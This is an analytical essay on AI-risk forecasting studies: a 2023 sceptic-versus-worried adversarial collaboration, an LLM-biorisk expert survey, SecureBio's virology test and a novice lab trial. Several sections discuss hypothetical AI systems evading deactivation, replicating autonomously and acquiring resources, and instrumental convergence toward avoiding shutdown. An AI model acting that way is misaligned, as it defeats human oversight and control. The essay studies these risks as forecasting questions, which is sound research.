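The institute ran that argument from 1 April to 31 May 2023, with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The worried group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, had recommended many of this group.

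The opponents disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Between calls, everyone argued on an online forum. Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each. They also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions that were written more carefully.

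The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31, partly because of the study's design. The researchers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and related material, and most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues do not describe giving the worried group similar preparation in the sceptics' arguments. The study was therefore a better test of whether the sceptics had overlooked something than of whether the worried group had.

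After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' rise means very little, because five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one raised a forecast only to correct a typing error, while the group's mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent. The worried group moved more consistently, with six members lowering their forecasts and none raising them.

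But the sceptics can't take much credit for those six changes. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six cited policy responses, including one who had halved an estimate of 60 per cent. Another of the three had mainly been thinking harder about regulation, perhaps partly because of the discussions. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a non-catastrophic AI takeover. The sixth gave no reason.

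### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the persistent gap. The two sides might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments, as the tournament's critics suspected. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or in the longer run. Or they might disagree about something more basic than AI.

At the end, the researchers checked for misunderstanding by asking everyone to give the best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory should not count for too much without real examples. The worried group reproduced these points well. The sceptics also knew that their opponents feared rapid progress, careless competition between developers, and the unsolved problem of making an AI system do what its makers intend.

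They left out one argument, though, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum summary. The worried group's own list began with the claim that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. One member of that group, whom the researchers call Teshi, thought this was where the two sides diverged. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of all the steps that lead to extinction and conclude that extinction is unlikely, while worried people multiply the probabilities of all the steps that lead to survival and conclude that survival is unlikely.

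Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they never asked participants directly whether the other side had understood them, and some participants volunteered that it had not. Still, one side put in a median of 80 hours and the other 31, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to unfamiliarity with the arguments.

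### The question about dangerous capabilities

The study's best candidate for narrowing the dispute was a question about a capability evaluation. ARC Evals, a research organisation now called METR, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The question was whether, by 31 December 2030, ARC Evals "or a project with similar objectives" would conclude that state-of-the-art models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication" (copying themselves without human help), "effectively acquire resources", and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

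With 11 people on each side, there are 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a worried participant. For 49 of these pairs, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question due to resolve by 2030, counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The runner-up, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without permission, ranked first for only seven pairs.

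The median sceptic thought a positive finding only 1 per cent likely, but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent on seeing one. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about AI and said a real demonstration would count for more. The median worried participant thought a positive finding 25 per cent likely. A negative finding would change this group's estimates more, because several more years of progress without these abilities would be mildly reassuring.

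Participants on both sides complained about the question's wording. A sceptic called James objected that the abilities might be present "only barely", and that the evaluators needed to find only an ability, not an AI system at large. The question didn't require the system to harm anyone or to be able to improve itself. James also expected a positive finding to make people strengthen their safeguards. Wesley, from the worried group, said his forecast varied enormously depending on what would count as resisting shutdown.

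The worried group disagreed about which way to update. Xander would have added ten percentage points, because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Zoe would have been a little less worried, because evaluators would have shown that they could catch such abilities in time. Riley thought the finding made both faster progress and a better policy response more likely, and did not know which would matter more. Better wording could resolve most of James's objections, but Xander and Zoe would still update in opposite directions even if the finding were perfectly clear.

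### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The study's headline result is that this question would be expected to remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement between one pair, Yael and Blake. The researchers ranked all 121 pairs by the share of their disagreement that the question would remove, and Yael and Blake were the median pair.

| | Chance of a positive finding | Risk estimate now | If positive | If negative |
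|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (worried) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a positive finding, calculated from the two people's odds as in the previous section, is 22.2 per cent. With this probability, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35 per cent on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues also report a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but they seem to have applied the logarithmic percentage to the ordinary gap. Weighting the two gaps in the table by the compromise probability gives about 21.7 points, a fall of one point (4.6 per cent), which does not change the conclusion.

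The table also shows why the figure is so low. Blake's estimate barely changes whatever happens, so any narrowing has to come from Yael. But by the averaging rule, Yael cannot expect Yael's own estimate to fall, so by Yael's own probabilities the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Only Blake, who thinks a positive finding is less likely, expects Yael's estimate to fall. The narrowing therefore depends on how much the two disagree about the chance of a positive finding. The compromise probability is about nine percentage points below Yael's, and Yael's two conditional forecasts are 11 points apart, so the expected narrowing is about 9% of 11 points, or one point.

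A question can therefore close a wide gap only if the opponents disagree sharply about the answer and at least one of them would change their mind a lot on learning it. Another pair, Flint and Riley, came closer to meeting both conditions. Flint gave a positive finding a 1 per cent chance and Riley gave it 55 per cent. Riley's risk estimate, which started at 30 per cent, would have risen to 35 per cent after a positive finding or fallen to about 24 per cent after a negative one. The same question was expected to remove 23 per cent of their disagreement.

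A positive finding would leave Yael and Blake further apart, both in percentage points and on the logarithmic measure, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's estimate would hardly change. Other sceptics would react far more than Blake, but the worried group's estimates start so high that even a tenfold rise in a sceptic's estimate from 0.1 per cent would close very little of the gap.

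Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a better question may exist, and they invite readers to find one. They also doubt that any single question could do much for people who disagree this widely, because if one could, they would already disagree less. This is slightly overstated, as an example of their own shows. In it, a sceptic at 1 per cent and a worried person at 40 per cent agree almost completely about what explosive economic growth by 2030 would mean and differ only on whether it will happen. Learning whether it happened would remove 99 per cent of their disagreement. The real participants didn't disagree in that way. When they supposed a positive finding from METR, the median worried participant was still at 25 per cent and the median sceptic at 1 per cent.

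### Each side wanted different evidence

The METR question was unusual because it was informative to both groups. The next table shows the value of information that some of the best questions had for the median member of each group, as a percentage of the maximum. All of these questions resolve by 2030.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
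| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their estimates | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year or more | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to aligning AI | 0.01% | 1.51% |

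Each side would have learned most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. This need not be tribal because, as Rosenberg and colleagues explain, if thinkers you trust have reversed their position by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But neither side trusted the other much in this way. A sceptic called Gus said the safety researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they could not convince him now, he was not sure why he should follow them later.

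The answers to questions like this can increase disagreement. Riley put the risk at 30 per cent, and would have lowered that to 15 if the safety researchers had halved their estimates and raised it to 33.8 if they had not. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would not have changed that estimate in either case. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so the probable outcome was that only Riley's estimate would change, rising slightly. Riley and Claire were the median pair on that question, and the answer was expected to increase their disagreement by about 10 per cent.

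Learning the answers to questions on several popular topics would not have changed the median forecaster's risk estimate in either group. One such question was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. The worried group thought this 80 per cent likely and the sceptics 10 per cent, the widest difference on any question in the study. Opponents may spend a lot of time on a disagreement like this because it is real and they can settle it, even though settling it would not affect the main dispute.

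One question failed even though both groups cared about its topic, which was whether AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. This hypothesis is known as instrumental convergence. The researchers asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030. One participant thought this would be too easy to show to justify changing a risk estimate. Another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging, which made the forecast "essentially meaningless".

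### A dispute about dates and about what counts as evidence

The groups were closer in one respect when they looked beyond 2030. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the world's population or a severe fall in human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. The worried group placed nearly all of this risk before 2100, at 35 per cent, while the sceptics placed only 7.6 per cent there and expected most of the danger after 2200.

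The groups were even further apart on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Yet both groups were about equally sure that "powerful AI", defined as exceeding human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields, would exist by 2100. The sceptics expected a long delay after that because some work would still need people, machines would be slow to master the physical world, and governments or companies might choose not to use what they had built.

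Much of the apparent agreement in the thousand-year result comes from widening the question to include outcomes far milder than extinction. On whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the worried group's median was still 12 per cent and the sceptics' 0.02 per cent. Even when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, so that survivors in remote places would not affect the answer, the worried group said 32 per cent and the sceptics 1 per cent. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast AI a thousand years ahead, and the participants themselves said the same about much shorter periods.

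Both groups were split internally on one longer-term question, which was how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought this would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Those who thought it would raise the risk saw such growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous, while those who thought it would lower the risk saw it as a sign that people could control AI well enough to profit from it. This was the most informative question for the worried group, at nearly 9 per cent of the maximum, but it was also among those expected to widen the gap between the groups.

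Rosenberg and colleagues finally looked for differences that were not specific to AI. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. The worried group thought it extraordinary that humans would survive alongside something cleverer than themselves, when so many large animals had died out after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics gave more to how slowly the world usually changes.

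Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this amounts to a difference in worldview. One asked whether the worried group trusts long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on AI, in which case it might be special pleading. Another thought the pattern followed from the positions themselves, since a sceptic can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain, in several steps, why it would happen. Testing this would require the same people to forecast something unrelated to AI, which the researchers say they would like to study.

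### Stubbornness or distance

People may have changed their estimates so little because they resisted arguments that should have moved them, or because the dispute is about events too remote for any argument or test now available to settle.

Experience in other fields lends some support to the first. Isch and colleagues approached 18 projects, and their results cover 29 scholars from 13 of them. About 34 per cent of these scholars reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and about 41 per cent said, in effect, "it's complicated". Some in the last group rejected the question because they considered a scientist's prior beliefs irrelevant to science. Others said they now knew when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did.

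Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Five scholars complained that their opponents had changed their minds too little. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side admitted a thorough defeat, and they raise the possibility of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. That concern is reasonable, because if every scholar in a dispute finds that the evidence favours their own side or neither, some of them are probably wrong.

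But the same answers could have a more innocent explanation. One arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not justified it because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. Scholars whose theories did well may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and those people might have reported worse experiences. Above all, the survey relied on memory. Isch and colleagues did not measure beliefs before and after the projects, so they could not compare what each scholar concluded with what that scholar should have concluded. They recommend that future studies make this comparison. Tetlock, who co-wrote both this survey and the report on the 2023 collaboration, had done so in his earlier work on political experts.

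It is harder to show that the forecasters in the AI collaboration were stubborn, because they had no results to respond to. The psychologists in the survey had collected new data together, whereas the forecasters had only exchanged arguments, and most of their questions won't be resolved until 2030. Their conditional forecasts already implied that answers to even the best of these questions would narrow the gap between their risk estimates only slightly, so it is unsurprising that discussing the questions narrowed it less.

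Motivated reasoning could still have affected the conditional forecasts, because someone who doesn't want to change their mind can say in advance that no result would change it. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the worried group is more tempted to do this, since its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster has little to lose by going from 0.1 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent. He took the failure to persuade the superforecasters as strong evidence that the arguments were not good enough, and said he would have felt quite differently if they had all risen to 1 or 2 per cent. His point about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show that the worried group's estimates are wrong, and the study didn't measure how much incentives mattered.

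The remoteness of the event explains more of the numbers. The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century, but differed by four centuries on when it would take over from humans. The most informative question for the worried group runs to 2070. Remoteness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the groups also disagreed about the near future, giving chances of 25 and 1 per cent to a positive finding from METR by 2030. Their risk estimates would remain far apart even after that question was settled, since they also disagree about how a demonstrated ability could lead to a catastrophe decades later. A test of what AI systems can do would not settle whether to trust a long theoretical argument or the historical record.

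The project did produce a little evidence on whether people change their estimates as they say they will. Members of the worried group often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. Then politicians began to pay attention, before most such policies existed, and a few members lowered their estimates substantially. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as inconsistent. If it is, these people moved more than they had said they would, which is the opposite of what stubbornness would predict. The comparison is loose, because nobody had asked them beforehand how a surge of political attention would affect their estimates. Also, when the worried group spent an hour on a question about AI regulation, their median forecast was 18 per cent if it passed and about 28 per cent if it did not, so they did expect regulation to matter.

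## A biorisk survey whose forecast dates were overtaken

Most questions from the 2023 collaboration will not resolve until 2030, so nobody can yet compare those forecasters' stated updates with their actual ones. A later survey by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), offered a quicker check. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the survey asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how much certain advances in AI would change their estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One advance was an AI system matching a top team of virologists on a difficult test. Most of the experts did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, two months after the survey closed. The paper reported both the forecasts and the test result that July.

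### What the experts forecast

Each expert first estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The experts then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios about what large language models might be able to do. In some scenarios, a model did well on a test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) or a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The main results assume that these tests took place in the first quarter of 2026. For questions about safeguards, the experts assumed that AI had enabled either 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus.

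The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four of the experts' median estimates.

| What the experts assumed | Yearly risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline forecast) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

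The institute recruited its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. People who go to such workshops may be more worried than most biologists, but the institute also surveyed 22 superforecasters, and their answers were similar. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters' and AI specialists' estimates of extinction risk had differed eightfold. An epidemic within four years may be easier to think about than human extinction within eighty, which could explain the closer agreement.

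The medians don't show how far apart the individual experts were. The institute's chart puts a 95 per cent confidence interval around each median, but that interval shows only how precisely a sample of this size estimates the median, and it can be narrow even if the experts disagree widely. A later survey suggests that they may have disagreed widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a different panel of 77 people a nearly identical question. The median was also 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the panel said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as much.

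A fivefold rise in the median also doesn't mean the typical expert's estimate rose fivefold. Suppose three experts start at 0.1, 0.3 and 2 per cent. If the first raises their estimate to 1.5 per cent and the other two don't change theirs, the median goes from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

The safeguards in the table's last row apply to both AI companies and firms that make genetic material to order. The experts assumed that AI companies kept the inner workings of their most advanced models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. They also assumed that major economies required these firms to screen customers and orders for genetic material. In 2025 the law did not require this screening.

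By the experts' median estimates, the whole package would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. This slightly overstates the effect of the safeguards on AI, because screening would also stop people who had never used a chatbot. If screening alone would have cut the baseline from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, for example, AI would still double the risk with the safeguards in place, from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The 0.4 per cent estimate is also for the influenza scenario, so it does not show how far the same measures would lower the 1.5 per cent.

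### How SecureBio built the test

The VCT comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test was meant to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers pick up from colleagues and seldom find in textbooks.

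Sixty-eight virologists, with an average of almost six years' research experience, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out general cell biology and a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with images. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a later full version of 279 questions, so scores from different years may not be strictly comparable.

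SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas in which that person claimed expertise, and they averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test, and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions they were given. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, also beat the median virologist. Google released it in February 2024, ten months before the institute's survey began, but SecureBio did not publish the test results until April 2025.

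The virologists scored low partly because of how the test defines a correct answer. Each answer is the consensus of a few specialists, so the test measures how often someone agrees with that consensus. SecureBio had expected individual experts to agree with it more often. SecureBio suggests that language models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists, which makes asking a model a little like polling them.

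A group of virologists should also come closer to the consensus than one working alone, which makes a team a harder standard to meet. The survey's threshold was the score of the best of five teams. Williams and colleagues say they measured the human teams because the survey had linked this threshold to a large increase in risk. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025, after the survey had closed, for a study of how a group of experts performs on the test. The experts were therefore forecasting when AI would reach a score that nobody yet knew.

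The institute concluded that o3 could match "a group of top-performing virologists". Its summary describes the threshold in one place as matching the top team and in another as outperforming it. If the model and the team scored about the same, whether o3 had met the threshold would depend on which wording was used.

The institute also thought it "likely" that AI had met a second condition, strong performance on the long-form questions about biological threats. This claim is weaker than the one about the VCT, for which the researchers had measured a human team's performance. Long written answers are also harder to score, because graders have to judge the quality of each one and can disagree about what counts as "strong".

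### What follows from a missed date

TIME reported the study in July 2025 under the headline *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. The magazine reasoned that the experts had said the risk would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI achieved a certain result, and that AI had now achieved it. By then, the experts had also learned which system produced the result and that it came at least five years earlier than most of them had expected. Either fact could change how much they thought the result raised the risk, so their 1.5 per cent estimate might no longer apply.

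A wrong date does not by itself refute a conditional forecast. The experts might have misjudged when AI would match the virologists but still been right about how dangerous that would be. Whether the error makes their risk estimate less credible depends on why they got the date wrong.

The respondents may have underestimated AI in general. If so, AI systems in 2028 will be more capable than they assumed, and their baseline and conditional forecasts were probably both too low. SecureBio's conversations with virologists who had worked on the test provide some evidence for this explanation. Almost all of them thought an AI model that matched them on such problems would make them much more productive, but all of them told SecureBio they didn't use language models in their work. People who don't use a technology may be slow to notice how good it has become. These virologists were not the institute's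 respondents, though many of the respondents also worked in biology.

The experts may instead have overestimated the virologists. Someone who assumed that a top team would score 80 per cent could have had an accurate picture of AI and still put the date in the 2030s. The team's real score would then change that expert's view of virologists rather than of AI. Matching it would be less of an achievement than the expert had supposed, so the conditional forecast would be too high. SecureBio was surprised by how poorly individual virologists did, and the survey's respondents could easily have made the same mistake. The institute could have distinguished the two explanations by asking respondents to predict the team's score and the AI's score separately.

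A result can coherently raise a risk estimate fivefold only if the forecaster gave that result at most a 20 per cent chance. An expert who had known in December 2024 how well existing models were doing would have thought the result more likely, and so would have needed a higher baseline or a smaller update. Replacing 0.3 with 1.5 assumes that the error was in the baseline rather than in the size of the update.

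### The system the experts had in mind

The experts may also have pictured a stronger system than o3. The scenario placed the test in early 2026, which gave them some reason not to imagine a 2030s model. But experts who expected the result much later would have been surprised by the early date. They could naturally have explained it by supposing that AI in general had advanced faster than they expected, and that the system also had the other abilities they expected of a 2030s model, such as guiding a novice through months of work.

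The o3 model reached the threshold while getting more than half of the test wrong. The test is also less demanding than such a project would be. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai, who works on these tests at SecureBio, calls the VCT "pretty limited" because it covers only single exchanges, in which a model answers one question.

An invented expert, Leila, shows how much this could matter. If AI matches the top team in early 2026, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system could guide a novice through a whole project, which would put the yearly risk at 1.8 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it is good at answering questions and little else, which would leave the risk at 0.3 per cent. Her conditional forecast is the weighted average, 1.5 per cent. After trying o3, she decides there is only a 25 per cent chance that it could guide a novice, so her estimate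 is now about 0.7 per cent. She has been consistent throughout, even though she has made only a third of her stated update.

On the other hand, Leila might reasonably raise her estimate because o3 met the condition about a year before the scenario assumed, which gives developers an extra year to improve on it before 2028.

But anyone can claim afterwards to have imagined a stronger system. The claim may be true, or it may be the kind of objection that Kahneman found easy to invent once he had seen a result. The institute could have guarded against this by asking the experts to describe the system they had in mind.

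### Why a test score worried experts as much as a practical effect

Another puzzle is that the experts' median risk was lower in the scenario that sounds much closer to a disaster. It was 1.5 per cent if AI matched virologists on a test, but 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus.

The order of the two figures means little, although both are medians for the same harm in the same year. The influenza figure comes from the questions about safeguards, which may have prompted the experts to think harder about the obstacles between making a virus and causing an epidemic. The difference is also small enough to be due to rounding. With 46 answers, the median is the midpoint between the 23rd and the 24th. Those two answers would produce exactly these medians if they were 1 and 2 per cent in one scenario and 1 and 1.5 per cent in the other.

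The two estimates are still oddly close. An AI system that could help half of all non-experts make a virus could presumably also match virologists on troubleshooting questions, so the influenza scenario is roughly a special case of the test scenario. The 1.5 per cent should then be an average over worlds where AI also helps this many non-experts and worlds where it does not. If the risk is 1.25 per cent in worlds where it does, it must be above 1.5 per cent in worlds where it does not, which would mean that AI is more dangerous if it passes the test without helping so many non-experts.

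An expert could defend this. The risk may come mainly from people who already have some training, and giving them constant access to advice on many kinds of virus could raise it more than enabling novices to make influenza. Influenza strains vary greatly in how dangerous they are, and someone who makes a virus may still be unable to start an epidemic. Some experts may also have read the test result as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in every area, whereas the influenza scenario directly described what AI had done.

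The experts may instead have been expressing a general level of alarm. Their median forecast rose to about 1.5 per cent for several quite different capabilities. When Parry and colleagues asked their own panel to suppose that half of novices with access to AI succeeded at three core laboratory tasks, the median was 1.3 per cent, though the harm in question also included outbreaks costing a trillion dollars. All these capabilities may be about equally dangerous, but someone working through a long list of worrying scenarios may also settle on a figure that feels worrying enough and give something close to it each time. The institute could test this by showing each expert only one scenario and comparing the groups' forecasts.

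Specialists disagree about how much weight to give a VCT score. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published in the week the results came out, treats the score as a reasonable proxy for useful skill in virology. It argues that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have had such skill until now, and that giving it to hundreds of millions raises the risk of a deliberate release by "orders of magnitude". The survey's experts estimated a smaller increase, by a factor of five. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considers the VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than two other widely used biology benchmarks, partly because it targets tacit knowledge. Those two benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions, however, and a score can be more informative than theirs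 but still less informative than evidence of what people can do with AI's help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes the VCT as measuring relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

### Other forecasts that AI overtook

Forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Across all subjects, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, both groups expected too little progress on AI, and the superforecasters were further off. Language models scored much higher than participants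 had expected on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

The same pattern appeared in the biorisk survey, with different people and a different kind of test. Parry and colleagues later mentioned that benchmark performance had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. When the institute published the survey, it was also preparing a panel that would ask experts about AI progress repeatedly. Such a panel can show whether people who have been surprised once start to expect faster progress or treat each surprise as an exception.

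The VCT results surprised SecureBio, which had built the test, and most of the institute's respondents had forecast the result for after 2030. Once the results came out, some people thought that nobody should have been surprised. The AI Frontiers commentary argued that models had been improving steadily in every scientific subject, so they could be expected to improve in virology too, and it cited results near or above expert level on several other biology tests. The argument is reasonable, and without the dated forecasts it would be easy to believe that experts had expected the result.

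Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In the laboratory trial described in the next section, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did. If forecasters tend to expect high test scores too late and practical help too soon, they may be too quick to assume that a model with a high score could make a novice competent. A conditional forecast of epidemic risk depends on that assumption. The two sets of errors come from different panels, so this is only a suspicion, but it suggests that the 1.5 per cent was more likely too high than too low.

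### Whether the experts changed their estimates

In July 2025, TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the same 46 experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would, and that this would take months. It is unclear whether the institute has since done so.

Although the survey by Parry and colleagues was not that follow-up, it offers an indirect hint. The institute did not hear about the laboratory trial until August 2025, so the 77 forecasters gave their first answers at least four months after SecureBio had published o3's score. If experts generally had made the update that the earlier group announced, the new panel's median would have been near 1.5 per cent. It was 0.3 per cent, the same as before the result, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage.

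This is weak evidence that people failed to update. The new panel had proportionally more superforecasters, and some of its members may never have heard of the VCT. Others may have thought that AI companies' safeguards had dealt with the danger, or that the test meant less than it had first seemed to.

Even a survey of the original experts would be hard to interpret if it asked only for a new estimate of the risk. An answer of 0.7 per cent could come from someone who was reluctant to change their estimate, or from someone like Leila who had found o3 weaker than the system she imagined. The institute would also need to ask whether each expert accepts that o3 met the condition, and what system they had pictured in the winter of 2024, though hindsight may have changed their answer to the second question.

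## A laboratory trial with predictions recorded beforehand

The Forecasting Research Institute soon had a better opportunity to compare stated updates with actual ones. In August 2025 Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, told the institute that it was running a trial to test whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. The institute surveyed forecasters before the results were available, then told them the results three months later and surveyed them again.

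### The trial and its result

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized controlled trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Such a trial assigns participants by chance to groups with and without the thing tested. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

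One group, of 76 people, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other, of 77, could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous biological requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the researchers assigned the groups.

The participants worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials and had to find out for themselves how to do them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The researchers registered this measure before the trial began, and registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. The staff who judged the samples did not know the groups either. After the trial, but before learning the groups, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task, which could only have added successes.

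Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks.

The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, the easiest of the three core tasks, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps followed one another, so a group in which more people start a task will tend to be ahead at every later step.

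Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping weakened between the second and eighth weeks. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, is quoted in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

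### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

With only nine completions in total, luck has a large effect on the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have been ahead, at 7.8 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

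Hong and colleagues' trial had less statistical power than they had planned. From pilot work, they expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At the actual rates, they calculate that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a trebling.

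The trial gives a much firmer answer about how often novices succeed at all. With four completions out of 77, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 13 per cent. So it is very unlikely that a quarter or a half of such novices, given these models and eight weeks, would complete the core tasks. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the trial paper, argues in a post for METR (2026) that this baseline was one of the most useful results, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do.

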